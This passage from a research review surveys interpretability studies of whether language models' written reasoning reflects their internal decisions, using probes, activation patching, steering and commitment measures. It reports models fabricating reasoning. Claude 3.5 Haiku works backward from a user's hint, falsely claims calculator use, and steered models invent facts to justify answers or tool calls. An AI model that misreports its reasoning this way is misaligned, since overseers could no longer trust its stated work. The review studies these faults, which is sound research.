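*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found the same trend in a single 9×9 grid with a key and a door. The team could decode the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The decoded position was within one step of the true one 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

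Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. Their plan decoder, a four-layer transformer, reads the activations at three tokens and predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't use its prediction for one move as input for the next. This makes it harder for the decoder to invent a plausible continuation. A prediction counts as correct at a given move only if that move and all earlier ones are right.

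| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the model's next move easier to decode but made longer sequences of moves harder to decode. Accuracy was close to zero beyond about eight moves, with or without reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the wider grid and toward the next move.

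Random guessing is a weak baseline, because real paths often continue in the same direction. The decoder could also work out part of a path from an approximate map. The tree-searching transformer traced whole paths with only six layers, so a four-layer decoder may be able to do some planning itself.

Even if these activations contain a plan, it wouldn't directly cause the later moves, because after each move the model gets a new prompt showing only the current grid and reasons again from the beginning. A correct prediction of the fifth move may therefore mean only that the model would make similar choices each time.

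A simple explanation for the loss of the map after reasoning is that the model has usually written down its move by then, and its attention heads can copy that move from the text. There is little need for the last few tokens to encode the goal's location, and the model can still attend to the grid in the prompt if necessary.

### Patching the goal

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by patching activations between pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They used only pairs where the two grids had no best move in common and the model chose correctly on both. A successful patch should therefore make the model choose the other grid's move.

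They patched the tokens for the whole grid, only the cells that had changed, or the tokens just before or just after the reasoning. In each case, they replaced the activations at layer 7, 15 or 23, or at all layers together.

None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the move, but patching all layers together always did. As a control, the researchers patched between grids where the best move was the same, and the model gave the same answer all 144 times. They conclude that no single tested layer controls the choice and that the relevant information is spread across layers.

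We can learn little about the goal from the success of the all-layer patches, because they don't isolate a representation of it. Replacing the activations for the whole grid at every layer is much like putting a different grid in the prompt. Patching every layer at the tokens just after the reasoning replaces everything the model has computed there, which may include the chosen move.

The failures matter more because they include the tokens and layer from which the probe decoded its map. Replacing the full activation there would have replaced the information the probe uses, yet the model moved as before. So there is no evidence that the decoded map guides the agent. The 58% result shows that many errors are consistent with the map, but not that the map caused them.

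The failures don't prove that the model ignores the information either. The researchers tested only three of its 24 layers. If they counted from zero, layer 23 is the last, and patching its output at a grid cell can't affect the answer because no later layer reads it. The model can also recover from a patch by reading the original grid at other layers. If the researchers kept the original reasoning text, that text may already have included the move.

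Single-layer edits have worked in other models. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi model's represented position at layer 11, the model chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position 93% of the time. When they inserted the features of random intersections instead, it did so only 8% of the time. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patching a different spatial state into a language model shifted its answers toward the path implied by that state. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18.

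Luo and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's moves by editing its activations at one layer. Steering along their probe's direction had little effect, so they looked at how the activations changed when one cell switched from free to blocked. Adding a direction learned from these changes at layer 20 altered 16.9% of the moves, and the model reached the goal on 64 of 100 maps instead of 58. Part of that gain may come from a rule that replaced moves into known walls with the probe's preferred move. The edit changed how the model ranked its possible moves but didn't give it a new goal.

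Okcu and colleagues found that the reasoning text had a much larger effect than most of their activation edits. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another in which the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move it had originally chosen from that prompt. Steering the last 12 reasoning tokens toward a chosen move worked 3.6% of the time, no better than steering in a random direction. Replacing the full activations of those tokens at one layer produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

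## Answers decided before the written reasoning begins

A language model can choose the steps of a written calculation to fit an answer it already has. Lindsey and colleagues traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for $\lfloor 5\cos(23423)\rfloor$ (5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down) and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4.

The model's reply looks like an ordinary derivation. It begins with true remarks about the range of a cosine and the meaning of rounding down. Then it gives the cosine as about 0.8, multiplies by 5 to get 4, and confirms the user's answer. But the model can't calculate this cosine directly, so it must have got the 0.8 some other way.

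### Working backward from a hint

The attribution graph for the "8" in "0.8" shows a path from the hint. Features for the hinted 4 combined with features for the 5, which came from the question and from the model's own earlier remark about multiplying by 5. They fed into features for dividing by 5, and these promoted the token "8". The model had in effect solved

$$5x = 4, \qquad x = \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.8,$$

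and presented $x$ as the cosine. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755. Five times that is about 3.78, so the correct answer is 3. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this working backward from a target a form of motivated reasoning.

To check the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of its features. Without suppression, the model gave "8" a probability of 67% after writing "0.". In the five suppression experiments, the most likely digit changed from "8" to "4" three times, to "9" once and to "3" once.

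They also changed the hint. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, the model gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The correct answer is 3, and any cosine from 0.6 up to just below 0.8, including the true one, gives 3 after rounding down. But the model wrote exactly 3 divided by 5, so it reached the right answer through a false step. With no hint at all, it wrote that it had used a calculator, gave the cosine as −0.8939 and answered −5. The graph for that reply contained no sign of a real calculation.

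When the researchers replaced the cosine with $\sqrt{0.64}$, which the model can compute, the model wrote 0.8, multiplied by 5 and answered 4 even when the hint was wrong. The graph showed features for taking the square root of 64. So the model calculated the token "8" forward here, but backward in the cosine case.

Like a planned rhyme, the hinted 4 counts as a target representation because the model uses it before reaching the outcome, in this case to choose an intermediate value. But this is one artificial problem, and the graph doesn't show why the model attends to the hint or when 4 became its target. The "8" comes partway through the reasoning, and the model may have started using the hint only when it needed a cosine it couldn't compute.

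### Reading a yes or no before the first step

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call reasoning post-hoc if the model determines its answer before it starts writing the reasoning. They looked for this answer at the last token before the reasoning starts.

They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. These models can follow instructions but haven't had the extra training that reasoning models get. The four tasks have yes-or-no answers. The model judges whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion follows from a few clues about the order of objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, or whether a statement about sports is plausible.

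Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the residual stream at the final colon. The researchers computed the probe's direction, $w$, as they would a steering vector, by subtracting the average activation before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers. They used 500 examples per task to compute $w$, then scored 500 new ones by the cosine similarity between each activation and $w$. The model had to answer with the letter A or B, and the researchers randomized which letter meant "yes" so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

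They report the result as an AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr(s_{\text{yes}} > s_{\text{no}}).$$

Suppose three "yes" examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two "no" examples score 0.5 and 0.2. The "yes" example scores higher in five of the six possible yes-no pairs, so the AUC is $5/6$, or about 0.83. A useless probe gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

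The table shows the range across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average. The last two columns come from experiments in which the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with a misleading version.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removing it | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 points | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
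| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 points | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 points | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |

The AUC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while writing out their reasoning, so less of the answer can be decoded beforehand.

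Individual models don't fit this explanation so well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, more than any other model, yet it had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC even though reasoning didn't improve its accuracy, which was about 62% either way. At that accuracy, many of its answers may have been close to guesses, which would be hard for any probe to predict.

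In the removal experiment, the researchers replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task with an ellipsis, then had the model finish the response. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They take this as the most direct evidence that the answer usually doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

But a model that can answer without the reasoning may not have decided on its answer before the reasoning begins. It runs more forward passes after the ellipsis, when it can still attend to the whole question, and it can work out the answer then. Three of the models changed at most 2% of their logical deduction answers when the reasoning was removed, although the probes for those models had an AUC of only about 0.7. Either the models computed the answer after the colon, or they represented it at the colon in a form that this probe missed.

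### Pushing the model toward the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction influences the answer. On questions that a model had answered correctly, they steered the model toward the opposite answer by adding a multiple of $w$ to the residual stream at every token after the prompt.

As a baseline, they steered with random directions that had the same length as $w$ and were perpendicular to it. The share of answers this changed tended to level off near 50%, the rate expected from a model reduced to guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task. Steering along $w$ changed more answers than the baseline for every model and task. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions had less effect on these larger models.

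The steered models justified their wrong answers in two characteristic ways. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the answer. One model, steered toward "yes" on a sports question, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, Gemma 2 2B repeated this and then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Another model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

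Many responses had both faults, and Cox and colleagues call these hallucinations. GPT-5-mini, the language model they used to sort the responses, labeled 108 of 200 randomly sampled responses as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailment. When it sorted the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Hallucinations became relatively more common as the steering got stronger, so part of the effect is probably general damage to the model.

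In the non-entailment cases, the written reasoning supported the old answer, but the model gave the new one. Steering therefore seems not to work only by changing the reasoning that the answer then follows. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed the model toward "yes" or "no" at that moment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer.

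The result also didn't hold for GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering had a negligible effect compared with the baseline. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Other reasoning models do respond to this kind of steering. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B as they decided whether to call a tool (an outside function such as a weather lookup). The prompts came from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks and included requests that the available tools couldn't handle.

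A linear probe predicted the decision just before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC fell when the models were about 5% of the way through their reasoning, then returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases.

The researchers built a steering direction from the activations before the reasoning, then added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. They report that this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings, the rate ranged from 11%, for stopping GLM-Z1-9B from calling tools on When2Call, to 79%, for making it call them on BFCL. As a control, they steered with a true-versus-false direction from an unrelated logic task, which flipped no decisions.

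One request was to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play the song. When steered toward a tool call, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Another request was to find a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the early probe gave a tool call a probability of 99.9%. Steering away from a tool call stopped the model from searching. It wrote that it might also need the name of the state, produced almost three times as much reasoning as it had without steering, and ended by asking for more details.

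Esakkiraja and colleagues used two language models to classify how steering changed the reasoning. On When2Call, the two agreed on 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the main change was that Qwen3-4B invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. The researchers read this as the model rationalizing a decision it had already made.

The reasoning may instead be part of how the steering works. The steering might lead the model to write that the user could want the volume changed, and the model might then act on what it wrote. A comparison within the study supports this. With the strongest push toward calling tools on When2Call, Qwen3-4B's decision flipped 62% of the time when it reasoned first and 29% when it answered without reasoning. On BFCL, the rates were 53% and 27%. If the reasoning only justified a settled decision, leaving it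 out shouldn't make the decision so much harder to flip. The gap could also arise because reasoning gives the steering many more tokens to act on, but what happens during the reasoning would then still affect the decision.

### Decodable early or decided early

Both studies show that a probe can often predict the model's answer before the reasoning starts. The probe may be detecting facts about the question that make one answer likely, so its success doesn't show that the model has already decided. Similarly, if a model only counts in twos, its later numbers can be predicted without the model planning them. In the tool experiments, some prompts came with no tools, and a probe that detected only the empty list would get those right.

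Cox and colleagues conclude that their probes find task concepts which, in the context of a particular question, are enough to determine the answer. They don't think the probes detect a state that means "my answer is A". When they applied the logit lens to the probe directions, many of the top words made no sense, but some fitted the task, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social acceptability. The concept "impossible" could become active as soon as the model reads about an iPhone at Iwo Jima. It would help the model answer even if the model still weighed the evidence before deciding.

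Misleading reasoning can change the early answer. GPT-5 made small edits to each model's own reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it, and the model then answered. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect and removing the reasoning changed few answers, the misleading edits changed 52% to 78% of answers. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it.

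The misleading text came from outside, so this doesn't show that a model's own reasoning often changes its decision. The tool experiments are closer, since the early and late predictions disagreed in up to a fifth of cases without any steering. Some of those disagreements may be real changes of decision, and others may be errors in the early probe.

An early state can also favour an answer that the model sometimes overrides. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to read the state just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 runs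 that went on to recommend walking and for 5 of 6 runs that went on to recommend driving.

The answer can't have been fixed as "walk" in those five runs. Either the model was leaning towards walking and something overrode it, or the oracle was detecting an association between short distances and walking. The oracle isn't very reliable, since it answered "drive" for only three of the six even when its input included the recommendation. But it doesn't favour "walk" on every input, because it gave that answer only 17% of the time on unrelated text.

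A better test of an early decision would edit the activations only at the last token before the reasoning. If the model then gave a different answer, the edit would have caused the change. Researchers could repeat the edit with the model's original reasoning pasted in after that token. If the answer still changed, the early state would be influencing it without going through the text. If the original answer came back, the early state would have affected the answer in the first test by changing what the model wrote.

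## The point in written reasoning where the answer stops changing

A model's answer may be readable before the model starts to reason and still change as it reasons. Researchers check for this by tracking the answer at each step of the written reasoning and looking for the point where it stops changing.

### Three ways to follow an answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on four-option multiple-choice questions. Each method uses the reasoning up to some point to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

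An attention probe reads one layer's activations at all the tokens so far, not just the latest one. It learns which tokens to rely on and combines their activations into a weighted average. In simplified form,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k\le t} e^{q\cdot h_k}}, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j h_j + b\Big),$$

where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $t$ is the latest token, and $q$, $W$ and $b$ are learned. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on reasoning cut off at random points, so that it would work at any length.

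Forced answering needs no training. The researcher cuts the reasoning short, adds the marker that ends it and the opening of an answer, and reads the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, which may differ from the answer it would have reached by continuing.

The third method uses a monitor, a second language model that is given only the text. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet lean toward an option.

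If the probe or the forced answer is right much earlier than the monitor, the model has an answer that its text doesn't reveal. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, where the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

On DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, an ordinary linear probe that reads one token at a time predicted only 31.85% of final answers at its best layer, compared with 87.98% for the attention probe. The model doesn't seem to keep its answer in readable form at every token, so a probe needs to find the tokens that contain it. Reading yes-or-no answers before the reasoning began was easier for single-token probes because they always read the same position.

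An attention probe trained on random labels as a control scored 28.24%. This control is weak because no probe could predict random labels for new questions, however much computation it did itself. Forced answering provides better support because it gave similar results without a probe.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three started much lower and improved gradually.

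To put a number on the difference, the researchers smoothed each accuracy curve and measured its slope in every 5% of the reasoning. The performativity rate is the average difference between the slopes,

$$\text{mean}\ \big|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\big|,$$

with forced answering in place of the probe for a second version. A rate near zero means that each stretch of text improves both predictions by about the same amount.

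| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, R1's text and its internal answer developed almost in step. In GPT-OSS-120B the rate only fell by about half.

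The rate compares slopes, so it can miss a constant gap. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 60% to 90% while the monitor's rose from 30% to 60%, the rate would be zero even though the probe was always 30 points ahead. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor. The monitor's instructions favoured "N/A" over an early guess, which probably widened the gap at the start of the easy questions.

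The probes may also have missed some early answers on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers trained them on MMLU-Redux and used them unchanged on GPQA-Diamond, where the probes were only 67.8% accurate for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. But forced answering doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%. By contrast, when R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1's reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

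Smaller models relied more on written reasoning. In versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, answers to MMLU-Redux questions were harder to decode at the start of the reasoning, and the gap between the probe and the monitor was smaller, particularly in the first half. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which an answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$, with $p_0$ for no reasoning at all and $p_n$ for the full text. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

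$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \underset{1\le i\le n}{\arg\max}\ \Delta_i.$$

They also sorted the sentences into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the first and last confidence, $\tau = p_0 + \tfrac12(p_n - p_0)$. When confidence is below the threshold, the model has no guess. When it is above, the model has a final guess if the forced answer matches the answer it gives after the full text, and a mid-guess otherwise.

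Suppose a model reasons for eight sentences and ends with the answer 24.

| Sentences read | Forced answer | Confidence $p_i$ | Change $\Delta_i$ | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.20 | | no guess |
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | no guess |
| 2 | 36 | 0.61 | 0.36 | mid-guess |
| 3 | 36 | 0.40 | −0.21 | no guess |
| 4 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.52 | final guess |
| 5 | 24 | 0.90 | −0.02 | final guess |
| 6 | 24 | 0.94 | 0.04 | final guess |
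| 7 | 24 | 0.95 | 0.01 | final guess |
| 8 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.01 | final guess |

The threshold is $0.20 + \tfrac12(0.96-0.20) = 0.58$. The largest rise is 0.52, so the boundary is at sentence 4, halfway through.

The largest rise may not lead to the final answer. If confidence in 36 had reached 0.80 at sentence 2, the rise there would have been 0.55, and the boundary would have fallen on an answer the model later dropped. In an appendix, Scalena and colleagues instead treat $p_i$ as the probability of the final answer's first token, which would avoid this problem.

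They applied the method to GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually jumped instead of climbing gradually. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Some runs went through one or more mid-guesses before the boundary, and these runs were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Mid-guesses almost disappeared after the boundary.

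The boundary's position depended mainly on the model family. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

### Changing the numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They raised or lowered each altered number by 1 to 5, then had the model answer.

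| Share of numbers changed | Original answer kept, changes before the boundary | Original answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers changed numbers after the boundary, the model still had all the intact working before it. When they changed the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. Changing half the later numbers still changed the answer 28% of the time, so that text does affect the answer.

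The number-changing method comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, who scored each reasoning step separately. They measured how much changing a step's numbers alters the probability of the model's final answer, once with the earlier steps intact ($N$) and once with the earlier steps changed too ($S$). The score is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac12\big(|N| + |S|\big).$$

A step counts as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. By this measure, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, wrote for a set of mathematics problems were decorative.

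Decorative and influential steps were mixed together, and later steps had higher scores on average. This need not contradict a boundary after which nothing matters, because the two methods measure different things. A late sentence that repeats the result is redundant as long as the earlier working is intact. If the earlier numbers are wrong, that sentence may give the model the right answer, which raises $S$. The text after a boundary may therefore work as a spare copy of the result. Scalena and colleagues caution that it could also have uses their test doesn't measure, such as helping with later questions in the conversation.

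### Model family or difficulty

Boppana and colleagues found that problem difficulty strongly affects performative reasoning, while Scalena and colleagues found that model family matters more. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which problems each group kept.

Scalena and colleagues dropped every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and kept only those in which confidence in the correct answer rose by at least 0.5 between no reasoning and the full text. These filters make it possible to study how an answer forms, but they remove the cases in which R1 was most performative on MMLU-Redux. The boundary figures therefore apply only to problems on which reasoning helped, and can't be used to estimate how often a model starts with its final answer. The filters also narrow the range of difficulty in which an effect could appear.

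The measures differ too. The boundary's position is a percentage of the whole text, so it depends on how much the model writes afterwards. If a model finds the answer after 100 sentences and then writes 400 sentences of checks, its boundary is at 20%. With only 50 sentences of checks, the boundary would be at 67%, even though the model still found the answer after 100 sentences. Gemma 4's boundary may be early partly because it writes long checks.

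Both findings can be true if difficulty largely determines whether a model needs to reason before it has an answer, and training affects how long it continues once it has one. Boppana and colleagues' results also differed by model, with GPT-OSS-120B's rate far higher than R1's on the same hard questions.

### Backtracking and the word "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", as if they were changing their minds. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label the steps at which R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They then picked out the 215 of 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which they classed as highly confident.

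The confident responses contained 0.020 such turning points per step, and the others 0.045. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Backtracking is therefore a sign that the model is less certain. But a ratio of about two doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

The timing was also inconsistent. In R1's answers to easy questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's confidence as in other ten-step stretches. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed considerably with the window length and the minimum size of a shift. A written reconsideration may reflect a change that has already happened inside the model, or writing it may help cause the change, and these data don't show which is more common.

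The word "wait" alone is a poor guide to whether the model has settled on an answer. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" and found them about equally common before and after the commitment boundary. This doesn't contradict the finding about turning points, because the monitor was instructed to label only real changes of course, while the count included routine checks.

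Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, independently found a sudden jump in the probability of the correct answer. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall. After a recall, the model typically re-examines a solution it has already reached.

Hwang and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which learned to reason from about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but each was about a quarter as likely to precede a very large rise in the answer's probability. A model may learn to write "wait" more easily than it learns to find a better answer afterwards. The evidence is correlational because they didn't intervene on individual uses of the word.

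Zhao and colleagues intervened on self-checks, and their examples show that even a correct check can have no effect on the answer. In one example, they changed the numbers in the working but left a correct check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. In another, the model used the check to recover the correct answer.

Models can also change their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal states instead of text, so their changes of answer can't be a habit of phrasing. In 32% of cases, the leading answer stayed the same for at least three steps before a different one replaced it and became the final answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model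 began with a superficial match and then corrected it.

### Commitment as a preference between fixed answers

Forced answering interrupts the model to ask for an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid inserting a question by comparing how likely the model is to continue with each of a fixed set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, they define

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } t) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text up to } t),$$

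where each probability covers a specified wording of the answer, such as "Verdict: yes". If the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.01, then $\delta_t = \log 8 \approx 2.08$, and "yes" has 89% of the probability that the two answers share.

The answer's onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text. Commitment is the earliest point before onset at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 and stays ahead from then on. The lead time is the number of tokens between commitment and onset. If $\delta$ runs 2.5, −1, 2.2, 3.1 and the model then writes "yes", commitment comes at the third value, because $\delta$ turned negative after the first.

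Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B mainly on whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, whether it is even or odd, and the verdict. In four versions of the test, including one that compared two sums, the average lead was 17 to 31 tokens. In a replication with stricter formatting, it was 3.5 to 13.7 tokens.

These leads show that the model's preference settled before the model stated its answer, but not that it settled before a reader could have worked out the answer from the text. In the basic version, the total appears two lines before the verdict, and anyone who sees it can tell whether it is even. The median lead there was 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the end of the total to the verdict, so the preference may have settled only once the model had written the total.

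The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. When Qwen3-4B compared the two sums, it settled early on a wrong answer in eight runs, with an average lead of 18.6 tokens.

Commitment is also much easier to identify afterwards than as it happens. A rule that stopped as soon as $\delta$ looked large and stable picked the eventual answer only about 52% of the time in the even-or-odd tasks, because early preferences often reversed. The same rule was 95% accurate on the comparison task. In the stricter replication, rules tuned on other runs were 90% to 100% accurate.

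Zhang and colleagues tested whether the settled preference has a causal role by steering the model's activations toward the other answer. At the strongest setting, this moved $\delta$ by 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6, and none of the model's written answers changed. The settled preference can be read out, but this experiment doesn't show that it controls the answer.

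### When the text keeps up with the answer

The written reasoning and the answer seem to develop together when the model can only obtain the results it needs by writing them down. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three training stages of Olmo-3 7B, an open model, on addition. Probes could read the carried digits from the model's activations, but swapping in activations from a sum with a different carry never produced the expected answer in 64 trials. The written reasoning had a clearer effect. Reasoning from the final stage, which had learned from rewards for correct answers, made all three versions more accurate than reasoning from the earlier stages did.

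Some decisions become readable only at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model at four points in its reasoning to predict whether it would act or abstain. Through the first three quarters, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end it was 0.976, but by then the probe may have been reading a decision that the model had already written down. If the probe read only the tokens at those four points, it could also have missed an earlier decision stored elsewhere, as the linear probes did in R1.

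Written reasoning can also make a model more confident in an answer without changing it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model forced to forecast without reasoning gave the same answer as its usual final forecast on 67% of questions. Reasoning concentrated more probability on the leading candidate on about two thirds of questions, so it would be too strong to call all of that text performative.

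A model may not be following the argument even when its forced answers improve with every sentence. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave models finished reasoning and asked only for the answer. In one setting, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy to 83.5%, and shuffling all the words lowered it to 69.6%. Much of the benefit came from words and short phrases, so forced-answer confidence may rise because a useful phrase has appeared rather than because the model has completed a step of a proof.

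*Drop the Act* (2026) separates three questions: whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, whether the written premises support the answer, and whether the written steps caused it. The methods in this section mostly address the first. If a student saw the solution at once and then wrote out a correct proof, the proof would look performative on the first question, even though its premises support the answer.

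Present evidence suggests that when a model can't solve a problem without writing, its written reasoning is a fairly good guide to its answer until its confidence jumps. After the jump, the reasoning can include doubts that no longer affect the forced answer, and readers can't reliably tell from the wording where the jump occurred. Written reasoning is a poor guide to the model's answer on recall questions.

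These studies do not show that a settled answer directs the text after it, as a target would. Researchers could test this by replacing the model's internal representation of the answer just after the point where it stops changing, while leaving the earlier text alone. If the later checks then supported the new answer, the model would be writing toward it. If they led back to the old one, the checks would be helping to determine the answer.

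## Reasoning steps as a path, and attempts to correct it

Besides forcing an answer after each reasoning step, researchers can track how the model's activations change from step to step. Each step's activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the points for a whole solution form a path. These paths run across written steps, usually at a fixed layer, whereas the paths for text from Thoreau's *Walden* ran across the layers of one forward pass.

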